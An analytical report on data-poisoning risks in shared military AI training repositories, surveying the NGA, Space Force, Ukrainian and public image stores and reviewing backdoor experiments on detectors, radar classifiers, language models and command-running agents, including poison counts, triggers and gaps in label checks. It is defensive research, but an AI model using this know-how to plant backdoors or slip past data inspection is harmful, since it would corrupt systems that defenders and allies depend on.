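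Labeling instructions may be a better target for an attacker than individual labels. According to NATO's description of a labeling facility, annotators follow guidelines that the client or the facility writes for each task, and AI tools help with some kinds of data. Suppose two annotators independently label each picture and a supervisor reviews their disagreements. This would catch a lone saboteur who calls a missile launcher a truck, but not a changed guideline that counts launchers with a covered rear as trucks, because both annotators would follow it and agree. Only someone who compared the labels with outside knowledge of the vehicles would notice.

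The size and scope of Sequoia do not show how NGA checks what it receives. The useful facts would be what share of the labels the government re-examines, who examines them, what error rate it accepts, and whether it keeps the earlier labels after a correction. A program this large very probably has some procedure for checking labels, but it is harder to guess whether that procedure is designed to catch deliberate errors as well as careless ones.

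NGA also buys finished analysis. In September 2024 it chose ten vendors for Luno A, a $290 million contract for unclassified computer-vision and analytic services based on commercial imagery (NGA, 2024). Presumably most of these vendors use models they trained on data they chose themselves. If so, poisoned data in NGA's collections would not affect those models, but NGA's label checks would not cover the vendors' training data either.

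### A labeling contractor with its own collection

Enabled Intelligence sells labeled data as well as labeling services. In June 2026 the company added more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine to EView, its library of ready-made training sets, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can obtain the footage. Peter Kant, the chief executive, said it is labeled for detecting aerial objects, classifying vehicles and recognizing activity on the ground. He did not disclose who supplied it or which defense agencies are customers.

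Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the video came from Ukrainian units, intermediaries or the internet, so they don't know who had a chance to alter it. The company may have good reasons to protect its suppliers, and it may tell customers more than it told a reporter.

DefenseScoop describes the footage as "pre-labeled, validated," and Kant expects it to appeal to customers who want to spend less time on labeling and validation. Customers who skip that work also lose a second check of the data. The company did not explain how it validates the data, but people can hardly have checked everything. Half a million hours of video is 1.8 billion seconds. If annotators labeled one frame per second and spent ten seconds on each, the work would take 2,500 people a year. Either software produces most of the labels or only a fraction of the frames have them.

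There is no evidence that the company mixes EView with its work for NGA. Still, anyone who compromised its labeling tools might reach both a government collection and a commercial one.

### The Space Force's Unified Data Library

The Unified Data Library (UDL) is a cloud data store that the US Space Force uses mainly to track objects in orbit. Space Systems Command, which develops and buys the Space Force's systems, says the library holds more than 300 types of data, in addition to data bought from companies. American agencies and allied partners can use it.

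The library takes in data from military sensors, companies and allies. Kratos' *Out of the Silos* reports that 18 nations and NATO get commercial tracking data through the JCO, a joint operation with 17 commercial partners, and much of that sharing depends on the library. The nations are counted here as receiving data, so the companies matter more for poisoning, since each runs sensors and software that the Space Force does not control.

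Contributors to the library decide who may see each item they add, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This controls read access more finely than most shared stores do, but it does not prevent a contributor from supplying false data to the people it has given access.

Space Systems Command's *SSC Unified Data Library and Space Fence establish Direct Sensor Connection* (2022) describes how the command admitted one source, the Space Fence radar, which tracks satellites and debris. Staff monitored, checked and confirmed the flow of data from the radar for 30 days, and then a review panel approved a permanent connection. That is considerably more than Advana required of the 78 systems it connected without an agreement. However, a trial at the start mostly reveals faulty connections, and it would not catch an intruder who took over a feed in its second year. The Space Fence is also a military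 radar, so its admission does not prove that commercial and allied feeds went through the same trial.

Tracking data can be checked in ways that pictures of vehicles cannot. Physics largely determines a satellite's path, and several sensors often observe the same satellite, so an invented position will usually conflict with the orbit calculated from earlier observations or with another sensor's report. An attacker would do better to make small changes that look like a maneuver, or to alter descriptive information, such as the satellite's purpose, which cannot be checked against the laws of motion.

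Officials have mostly described live use of the library. In Kratos' *How the Unified Data Library (UDL) Will Help the U.S. Air Force*, an official named Carrigan explained that General Raymond, then the head of the Space Force, directed in January 2021 that the library serve as the data layer for the service's operational data. Operators consult it to learn where things are now. But its years of stored observations would also be an obvious training set for a model that flags unusual maneuvers, and developers could use them that way without changing the library. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalog of cyberattack techniques, warns that attackers may poison archives, simulated scenes and routine spacecraft status records, and that operators would then upload the resulting model to a satellite as an ordinary software update.

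The Unified Data Library's reach has been growing. After GAO criticized how the Space Force was using it, the service began converting it from a prototype to a regular, funded program in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Calvelli details plans to better integrate Unified Data Library into Space Force* (2024). Defense Daily reported that GAO had recommended a plan for how programs would use the library to access and manage their space-tracking data. More integration makes the library more useful, but it also means more programs depend on the same feeds.

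In April 2025 the service awarded the company Raft a $2.9 million contract for a gateway, software through which other systems reach the library's data, according to Space Systems Command's *API Gateway to Boost USSF Space Superiority Through Enhanced Data Access* (2025). A gateway can make traffic easier to guard and log, but it also adds pipeline code that an attacker could alter.

### Ukraine's drone footage

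Ukraine has published more about its collections than the United States has about Maven's, partly because it wants foreign companies to use them. Over 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, recording many terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Avengers Labs takes its frames mostly from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and aircraft such as Shahed drones. The material comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The Avengers system has also collected video from closed-circuit cameras, ThePrint reported.

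Commercial products feed DELTA too. According to the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, Ukrainian authorities increasingly require drones and reconnaissance systems to connect to shared battlefield software. The American company Skydio has linked its drones to DELTA, and other developers have linked an acoustic sensor network and a tool that analyzes group chats and intercepted Russian messages. The ministry has not said how much of this data ends up in training sets. Intercepted messages are unusually exposed to poisoning because the enemy writes them.

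Many people can add data to DELTA, but each can add only a little, and someone must select a frame before it enters the Avengers collection. The ministry gives preference to data with practical value in combat. Whoever selects the frames has more influence over the models than any drone crew, and the ministry has not identified them in its announcements.

The announcements also don't explain who draws the boxes and writes the labels. The ministry declined to provide any information about Avengers for the news agency report that ThePrint carried. Some Ukrainian military video has gone to commercial annotators. Label Your Data, a labeling company, says its staff marked target locations in drone video for an artillery-correction algorithm, working with soldiers in eastern Ukraine and using encryption and restricted access. That project was separate from Avengers, and the account is the company's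 own advertising.

A developer who builds AI drones for the National Guard and goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that the difficulty lies in getting enough properly labeled and cleaned data, and that label quality matters far more than model quality. More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders also described battlefield data to the outlet as very uneven. Uneven data helps a saboteur because a reviewer who finds hundreds of false labels every week will correct them and move on, rather than ask how each one got there, as they would in a tidy collection.

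Ukraine quickly let more companies train AI on the footage. On March 12, 2026, the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which set the procedure for an experimental project on military AI, according to the law firm Asters. The defense minister announced the same day that allies could train drone software on the data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Partnerships followed with Germany in April and Britain in August, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies in September to propose uses for the platform.

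Applicants to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against them and no presence in occupied territory. The Brave1 Dataroom also requires companies to pass a security check, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. These rules screen the companies that train models but not the people and devices that supply the footage.

Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers at admitted companies submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs it, and that they cannot copy or extract the data. Livingstone reported that the ministry also removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect soldiers.

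Several of these safeguards against theft also affect poisoning, some by making it easier to correct and others by making it harder to detect. British companies cannot download the collection, so no stray copies circulate, and the ministry can correct the master copy and ask everyone to retrain. Earlier arrangements may have been looser, since Livingstone notes that Ukraine had already shared training data with allies before it opened the platform. A company that cannot browse the pictures freely, however, will have trouble noticing strange ones. Removing details that identify a unit or place protects the crew but may leave a company unable to tell that all the odd frames came from one sector of the front.

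Myronenko's description does not make clear whether submitted code can alter the shared collection. A careful operator would give each company a read-only copy, and Ukraine may well do so, but the ministry's announcements of Avengers Labs and the Dataroom do not address this. They also do not mention versions. Versions matter more than usual here because the collection changes all the time, so two companies that train a month apart use different data. If someone later discovers poisoned data, the ministry will need to know which frames each company received.

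The platform follows NIST guidelines and large firms audit it every year, according to UNITED24 Media. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that the platform was created earlier in 2026, so the yearly audits have almost no history yet. A security audit may also leave out the labels.

In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, Britain and Ukraine undertake to cooperate on secure pathways for data and computing and on "joint assurance", but the declaration creates no legal obligations. The two governments expected to propose further arrangements within a few months. They also intend to share the results with trusted allies by mutual agreement, so any poisoned data could affect more countries.

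The first British product comes from a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cable into a sensor that can detect intruders. The British government plans to install it at a defense site and has suggested airports, prisons and railways as later customers. A fault in the Ukrainian data could therefore affect a British security system whose operators have no reason to think about the war.

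### Public collections

Weapon developers also use publicly available data. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer to train small models on small datasets, because the models must run on cheap chips and need frequent updates. A company may collect examples during its own battlefield operations, take them from social media, or train in a protected environment on data that the authorities have filtered from the ministry's collection. Only the filtered data passes through a government store. Small datasets are also easier to poison if an attack's success depends on the proportion of examples that are poisoned.

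Two older American collections are standard material for defense researchers. xView, released in 2018 by NGA and the Pentagon's innovation unit, consists of commercial satellite images in which annotators marked about a million objects of 60 kinds, mostly civilian ones such as cars, buildings and ships. The labels went through three stages of quality control. MSTAR, made in the 1990s for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force, contains radar images of military vehicles, including T-72 tanks. Its labels are unusually trustworthy because the people who collected the images placed known vehicles in front of the radar, so no one had to identify the vehicles from the images.

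Both are finished collections, so they are safer than a store that takes in new frames every day, because contributors cannot quietly add to the original. The danger is that researchers often take copies from whichever website has the data in a convenient format, and whoever prepared a copy could have changed it. A developer can detect changes by comparing the copy with the original, but only while the original remains available.

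*Z-FPV-v1*, a newer public dataset, shows "waiter" drones, small attack drones that lie in wait for a target. No public collection of such images existed, so the dataset uses footage that people had reposted on social media. Annotators labeled a few key frames by hand, used a tracking program to carry the boxes through the frames between, corrected the results manually and reviewed them independently. This careful labeling offers less protection against footage that someone staged or edited before posting it. An army that wanted to mislead its opponent's detectors could post such footage at almost no cost.

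The tracking program can also multiply an attacker's false labels. If annotators label one frame in 30 and the software fills in the rest, one false box can produce 30 false examples, though reviewers may catch the error.

### The stores compared

The table lists what officials, contractors and reporters have disclosed. "Not stated" means that store's published announcements omit the point, and "unclear" means the public evidence is inconclusive.

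| Store | Who contributes | Who labels | Who trains on it | Checks and versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA imagery for Maven | US military and intelligence satellites and aircraft | Enabled Intelligence, by hand | Maven and other military and intelligence programs | Unclear |
| Enabled Intelligence's Ukraine footage | Undisclosed | The company sells it already labeled | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries | Company calls it validated; method and versions not stated |
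| Unified Data Library | Military sensors, companies, allies | Mostly measurements, which need no hand labeling | Unclear; the main known use is live | 30-day trial for one radar; unclear for other feeds |
| Avengers Labs | Drones and other cameras, mostly through DELTA | Not stated | Ukraine's ministry, Ukrainian companies and foreign partners | Yearly security audits; label checks, write access and versions not stated |
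| Brave1 Dataroom | Ukrainian service members | Not stated | Over 100 Ukrainian companies | Security check on companies; label checks, write access and versions not stated |
| xView and MSTAR | Commercial satellites; a military radar program | Annotators for xView; known vehicles for MSTAR | Anyone | Three-stage label review for xView; fixed original releases |
| *Z-FPV-v1* | People who post war footage | Its makers, with tracking software | Users who request access | Manual correction and independent review of labels |

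Official documents describe labeling in most detail for a small public dataset and in least detail for the stores closest to fielded weapons. Secrecy accounts for part of this. Publishing exact label checks would help an attacker pass them, so the lack of published detail doesn't mean that the checks are missing. But officials have described their protections against copying and spying, even though that could also help an attacker, and have said much less about protection against false data.

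Some of these stores probably overlap, although nobody has published enough to measure by how much. The same drone video could be in DELTA, in a company's library and on social media. A developer who trains a model on one store and tests it on another may wrongly think the test is independent, and a test that shares footage with the training data can miss a backdoor.

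## Experiments on how much poisoned data an attack needs

An attacker with write access to a repository must still alter enough of it to change a model. Two groups of researchers published experiments in 2025 that seem to support opposite answers to how much is enough, 40% of the images or only 250 items. One corrupt labeler could alter 250 items in under an hour but could not alter 40% of a store of millions of frames.

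### A weak attack on military vehicles

The experiment closest to a weapon is in *AutoDetect* (2025), by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They attacked object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, and built a method for finding poisoned images. Because large military collections were unavailable, they assembled their own from public online sources. It has 1,456 images containing 2,438 labeled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

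The researchers took two detectors already trained on other pictures, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, and fine-tuned them, or continued their training, on the new images. They blended a small square patch into some of those images and changed the labels to "military truck". The patch was meant to make the finished model call any vehicle a truck. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels a side in an image 320 pixels wide.

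Each model then ran on the test images twice, once clean and once with the patch on every image. The patched images gave the attack success rate, and the clean ones gave an F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the percentage of the model's detections that are correct and R is the percentage of real objects it finds, so a perfect model scores 100.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
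|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

With a fifth of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time at each of the nine patch sizes. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from poisoning 40% of the images and using the largest patch, but this also cut YOLOv3's F1 score from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that a developer would notice.

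Even the 52.2% may not measure a backdoor. In many cases, the models called vehicles trucks about as often in clean images as in patched ones, and sometimes more often. They had apparently learned from the false labels to call many tanks and cars trucks, with or without a patch. The table fits this reading because attack success and damage to clean performance mostly rose together, whereas a working backdoor leaves clean performance nearly intact. For example, YOLOv10's best result at a 30% rate came with its lowest F1 score at that rate.

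Liezenga and colleagues doubted that the attack was practical. They found no clear relation between patch size and success, so an attacker would need trial and error on the defender's own setup to find a combination that worked. Inspecting the data or testing the model on a correctly labeled set could also reveal false labels on 20% or more of the images. The test only works if its labels come from outside the poisoned collection.

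However, they wrote that even a 17% success rate could cause trouble in a military operation, and that stealthier attacks already exist for classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. They expect a much greater risk than they measured if someone adapts those attacks to detectors.

### 250 documents in a language model

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models, the systems behind chatbots, from scratch. The experiments, described by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, were the largest of their kind at the time. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. For the two smallest sizes,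 the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

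Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new text, so that a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the poisoning rate. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

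They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. If s is the attack success rate, m the poison count and n the size of the training set, then

s = (2/n)^(0.9^m).

With no poison, m is 0, the outer exponent is 1, and s is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and moves s closer to 1. The size of the set has little effect. According to the formula, an attacker who wants 90% success needs about 17% more poisoned examples in a set of 100 million than in a set of 10,000. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because the largest set had 100,000 examples, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their results.

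Further training weakened the backdoors, though. When the researchers trained poisoned models to do the opposite of the backdoor, answering German questions in English, the attack's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 and almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In other fine-tuning runs, where all the poisoned data came first, a long period of training on clean data afterward also brought the rate close to zero. Continued retraining might help a military program, but only if the new data is clean, which the program can't assume if it draws again from the same poisoned repository.

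### Later tests of count against share

Several teams have since checked whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested this most directly by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model 161 times to give it a hidden backdoor. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the paper's 90% threshold for success, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

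This supports Souly and colleagues' main point, because a huge share of poisoned data didn't make up for a small number of poisoned examples. But the number required isn't always 250. It barely changed with the amount of clean data in either experiment, but it was more than ten times higher for the *SilentCall* backdoor than for switching GPT-3.5 to German. In the *SilentCall* experiment, clean data also kept the behavior tied to the trigger, so an attacker who added more poisoned data than there was clean data would expose the backdoor.

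In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers used poisoned examples to make models leak private training data that others had contributed. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 while the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The share of data they could extract nearly word for word stayed between about 6% and 7.5%.

There is less evidence from images, but some of it points the same way. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned models that learn from images paired with captions, holding the poisoning rate constant while enlarging the dataset. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then leveled off, whereas it should have stayed flat if only the rate mattered. The poison was in the captions, so this is only partly a result about images.

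A harder behavior needed far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They wanted a trigger to make the agent run a malicious command even after the later training, which used only clean data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, their largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string placed in other material that the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. These percentages overstate how often a single attempt works, because a prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

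Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data with the rare string. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that had been enough to produce gibberish, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. In the comparable run with 0.1% of the data poisoned, it did so on 20%. Because the total amount of text was the same in every run, the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. They suggest that 250 documents would achieve very little against a model that must learn a complicated action and keep it through later training.

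Poisoning that damages a model's general performance follows a different rule from backdoor poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text for a series of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This loss, D, grew with the poisoning rate r as D ≈ C·r^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They proved that a would generally be 2 if the model responded smoothly to poison. The fitted values were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

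If a repository grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned items stays the same, the poisoning rate falls to a hundredth. D then falls by a factor of 100^a, which is ten if a is 0.5 and ten thousand if a is 2. Growth therefore protects a model's overall quality but gives little protection against a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned items. This is a problem for defenders because a fall in quality is the sign they are most likely to notice.

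### Why the two results differ

The Dutch experiment can't show whether the attack depended on the proportion of poisoned images or their number. Liezenga and colleagues used a collection of fixed size, so when they doubled the poisoning rate from 20% to 40%, they also doubled the number of poisoned images. Souly and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

The detectors also saw roughly as many poisoned examples as the language models did. Twenty percent of 1,456 images is 291, and the true number was somewhat lower because the team set some images aside for testing. The detectors saw each poisoned image 30 times, because the fine-tuning made 30 passes over the data, but the backdoor still didn't take hold. The remaining question is why the detectors learned so little from each poisoned image.

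The difference probably comes partly from the behavior being taught. Writing gibberish after a rare string is easy to learn because nothing in the clean text contradicts it. A detector trained on patched tanks labeled "truck" is also trained on many ordinary tanks labeled "tank". It can learn that the patch matters, or it can just become less confident about tanks, and it seems to have done the latter.

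The choice of images also affects how often an attack succeeds. BadDet, the attack that Liezenga and colleagues adapted, was originally tested on YOLOv3 with everyday photographs, also at a 30% poisoning rate. It succeeded 75.7% of the time on VOC2007, which has about 10,000 images, and 48.5% of the time on MS COCO, which has 328,000. On the 1,456 military images, the best YOLOv3 result at that rate was 28.9%. Success did not rise steadily with the size of the collection.

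Models trained on simple pictures are much easier to poison. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in basic classifiers of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. At poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, the attacks succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Recognizing a centered digit is very different from finding a half-hidden vehicle, so these results are weak evidence about weapons.

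The choice of trigger may be the largest factor. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked YOLOv3, the detector TNO used, but its trigger was a whole scene of a person holding an umbrella overhead. Success rose with the poisoning rate and leveled off above 0.9%, while ordinary performance stayed steady. TNO's best result took more than 40 times that rate. The umbrella scene is large and includes the object being detected, whereas TNO's trigger was a semi-transparent patch in the top left corner, 25 pixels on a side, that covered only 0.6% of the picture. The two teams also used different images and tests, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap, but a detector like YOLOv3 clearly doesn't always need 40% poison.

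Liezenga and colleagues added their patches by computer and did not know whether a patch painted on a real tank would have the same effect. *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks with artificial triggers carried over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. *DETOUR* (2026) addressed this problem by using an ordinary mug as the trigger, and reported that it set off the backdoor at different distances, positions and camera angles. An army would need similar reliability from a marking on a vehicle that is moving, dirty and partly hidden.

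The false labels explain why TNO's detectors got so much worse on clean images, but they can't explain why the Dutch attack was weak, because false labels normally help the attacker. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two image attacks that left every label correct. With 10% of the pictures poisoned in the class that the attacker wanted the model to choose, one attack succeeded 48.18% of the time and the other 1.78%. The main experiments required poisoning half of that class.

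When the poisoned examples have correct labels, the amount of poison needed also depends heavily on the data. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), an attack came close to 100% success with 1% to 2% of a set of film reviews poisoned, but the same attack reached only 60% with 10% of a hate-speech collection poisoned.

Fine-tuning an existing model instead of training from scratch doesn't by itself explain the difference, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in both cases. Training settings can still change the number needed several-fold. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5 rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know a military program's training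 settings can't calculate the minimum in advance and would have to add extra poisoned examples to be safe.

### Radar images

Militaries also use synthetic aperture radar to recognize vehicles and ships. It builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The images are covered in speckle, a grainy noise caused by the way the echoes combine, so an altered image is hard to spot by eye.

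*CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a nearly invisible backdoor for radar classifiers and describes it as the first attempt of its kind. The researchers tested it on six types of neural network, using MSTAR's military vehicles and FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from a Chinese satellite. It beat five existing attacks on both success rate and invisibility. Their procedure searched for the best compromise between those two goals while keeping the model accurate on clean images. It did not search for the smallest amount of poison, so the results don't show whether radar models behave more like TNO's detectors or like language models.

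Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* that speckle can also hide a trigger from automatic checks. They studied federated training, in which several organizations train a model together by sending updates to a central server while keeping their images to themselves. A compromised contributor can poison its own images and labels, and the server can't look at them. Defenses designed for ordinary photographs often mistake the natural variation of speckle for tampering and raise too many false alarms. Federated training would suit allies who want a common model but won't share raw imagery, though it would expose each ally to poisoning in the others' data.

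Another weakness is the background of MSTAR's images, which show each vehicle in the center, surrounded by clutter. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) includes a robustness test that ties the background speckle to the type of vehicle and leaves the vehicle itself unchanged. A model trained on such images could learn to recognize the speckle around a tank instead of the tank, and a label check would not catch the manipulation.

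### What this means for repositories of different sizes

Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs diverge quickly as a repository grows, depending on whether they assume a fixed poisoning rate or a fixed count. The table uses two rates, 40% (TNO's best result) and 0.9% (the umbrella attack), and two counts, 250 (the gibberish backdoor) and 1,000 (the level at which *SilentCall* usually succeeded).

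| Items in repository | Poisoned items at 40% | Poisoned items at 0.9% | Share if 250 are poisoned | Share if 1,000 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 90 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 million | 400,000 | 9,000 | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 40 million | 900,000 | 0.00025% | 0.001% |

If a corrupt labeler needs ten seconds for each false label, 250 false labels take about 42 minutes, whatever the size of the repository. Mislabeling 40% of a repository of one million items would take about 139 eight-hour days, and 40% of 100 million items would take more than 50 working years. An attacker who had to mislabel 40% of the data would need to change the code that processes it or gain an administrator's account, because labeling by hand would take too long.

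In a small repository, an attacker needs fewer poisoned items if the requirement is a percentage of the data than if it is a fixed count. In the smallest repository, 0.9% is only 90 items, compared with a fixed count of 250. The two requirements are equal when r·n = m, which for 0.9% and 250 is at about 28,000 items. Small curated collections, the kind closest to weapon models, can fall below that size.

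If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items, random inspection becomes much less useful as the repository grows. A reviewer who checks k randomly chosen items has a chance of about 1 − (1 − r)^k of seeing at least one poisoned item, where r is the fraction of items that are poisoned. With 250 poisoned items and 1,000 checks, the reviewer is almost certain to see one in a repository of 10,000. The chance drops to 22% in a repository of one million and to about one in 400 in a repository of 100 million. At TNO's 40% rate, ten checks are enough at any of these sizes. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned item on sight.

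An attack depends on how many poisoned items reach a model's training set, and most programs take only part of a repository. If a program draws 10,000 images at random from a million, the attacker must poison 25,000 images, or 2.5% of the repository, to get 250 into the training set. For a random sample of a given size, getting a fixed number of poisoned items into the training set therefore requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the repository.

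Programs rarely sample at random, though. A team building a detector for one type of launcher will take every picture of that launcher. If the repository has 3,000 of them and an attacker poisons 250, all 250 end up in that team's training data, while they make up a negligible part of everyone else's. Large repositories therefore protect models trained on a broad mixture of data more than specialized ones.

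### The missing experiment

None of these studies used a large operational military collection. TNO's images came from the internet, mostly showed large vehicles from ground level, and covered three classes. MSTAR is a carefully staged set from the 1990s. The umbrella and mug attacks used civilian scenes, and the best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from experiments on text.

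In Ukraine's Avengers collection of 5 million annotated frames, the 40% rate would mean 2 million poisoned frames and the 0.9% rate 45,000, while a count of 250 would be 0.005% of the total. Real collections also differ from laboratory ones in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so 250 poisoned frames could come from ten seconds of footage, and a model might learn much less from them than from 250 separate pictures. But honest mistakes in battlefield labels can hide deliberate ones.

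Liezenga and colleagues called for large, representative military datasets, including some with real patches photographed in the field. The most informative experiment would copy the design of Souly and colleagues. Researchers would train the same detector on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million images of military vehicles, poison the same number in each set (a few hundred or a few thousand), and test whether the attack succeeds less often as the clean data grows. Training small detectors costs far less than training 72 language models, so a ministry that owns such a collection could afford to run the experiment, and could do so without publishing any images.

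## Experiments on how one poisoned dataset affects many models

The usual argument against sharing data is that one alteration reaches every model trained on the data. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Lohn's brief, warned that if someone contaminates a pretrained model, "all the systems that depend on it may also be contaminated". In experiments, the share of models affected has ranged from almost none to nearly all.

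The same poisoned data can affect models in different programs if the models are trained on it directly, fine-tuned from one pretrained model that was, or trained on examples that an affected model labeled or generated. Researchers have tested all three routes, but nearly always with text or civilian images.

### Different designs trained on the same data

Ten programs might train different neural networks on identical images from a repository. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, tested a small version of this situation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of about 1,300 pictures each. They gave every class its own faint pattern, added each pattern to a few pictures and relabeled those pictures as the pattern's class. They then trained two ResNets, which combine information from small neighborhoods of pixels, and a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the picture.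 The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over all 1,000 classes.

| Poisoned pictures per class | Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

With two poisoned pictures per class, a program that happened to choose the transformer would have been nearly safe, while the two programs that used ResNets would have had a working backdoor. Four times as much poison removed most of the transformer's protection.

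Lin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to design their patterns, which probably helped the attack work on the ResNets. But simpler triggers have also failed on transformers. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoning 1% of the pictures with the BadNets attack failed on the two smaller of three vision transformers, and the researchers had to raise the rate to 10%.

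Weapon programs mostly need detectors, and *BadDet+* compares four detector designs on photographs of traffic signs. One attack put a blue square on some signs and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. Another put the square on signs and deleted their bounding boxes, to teach the detector to ignore marked signs.

| Detector | Relabeling: marked signs given the attacker's label | Relabeling: marked signs still given the true label | Deletion: marked signs missed | Deletion: real signs with physical marks missed |
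|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93% | 34% | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% | 86% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 94% | 6% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% | 3% | 65% | 36% |

The relabeling attack transferred to every design by the measure in the first column, but Faster R-CNN also gave 86% of the marked signs their true label, so it usually drew two boxes with conflicting names on the same sign. An operator would notice that, but would see little sign of trouble with YOLOv5. The deletion attack, which is the one an army would want for hiding its vehicles, ranged from almost useless to almost perfect depending on the design. An attacker who did not know which detectors the programs used could not predict how many would fail.

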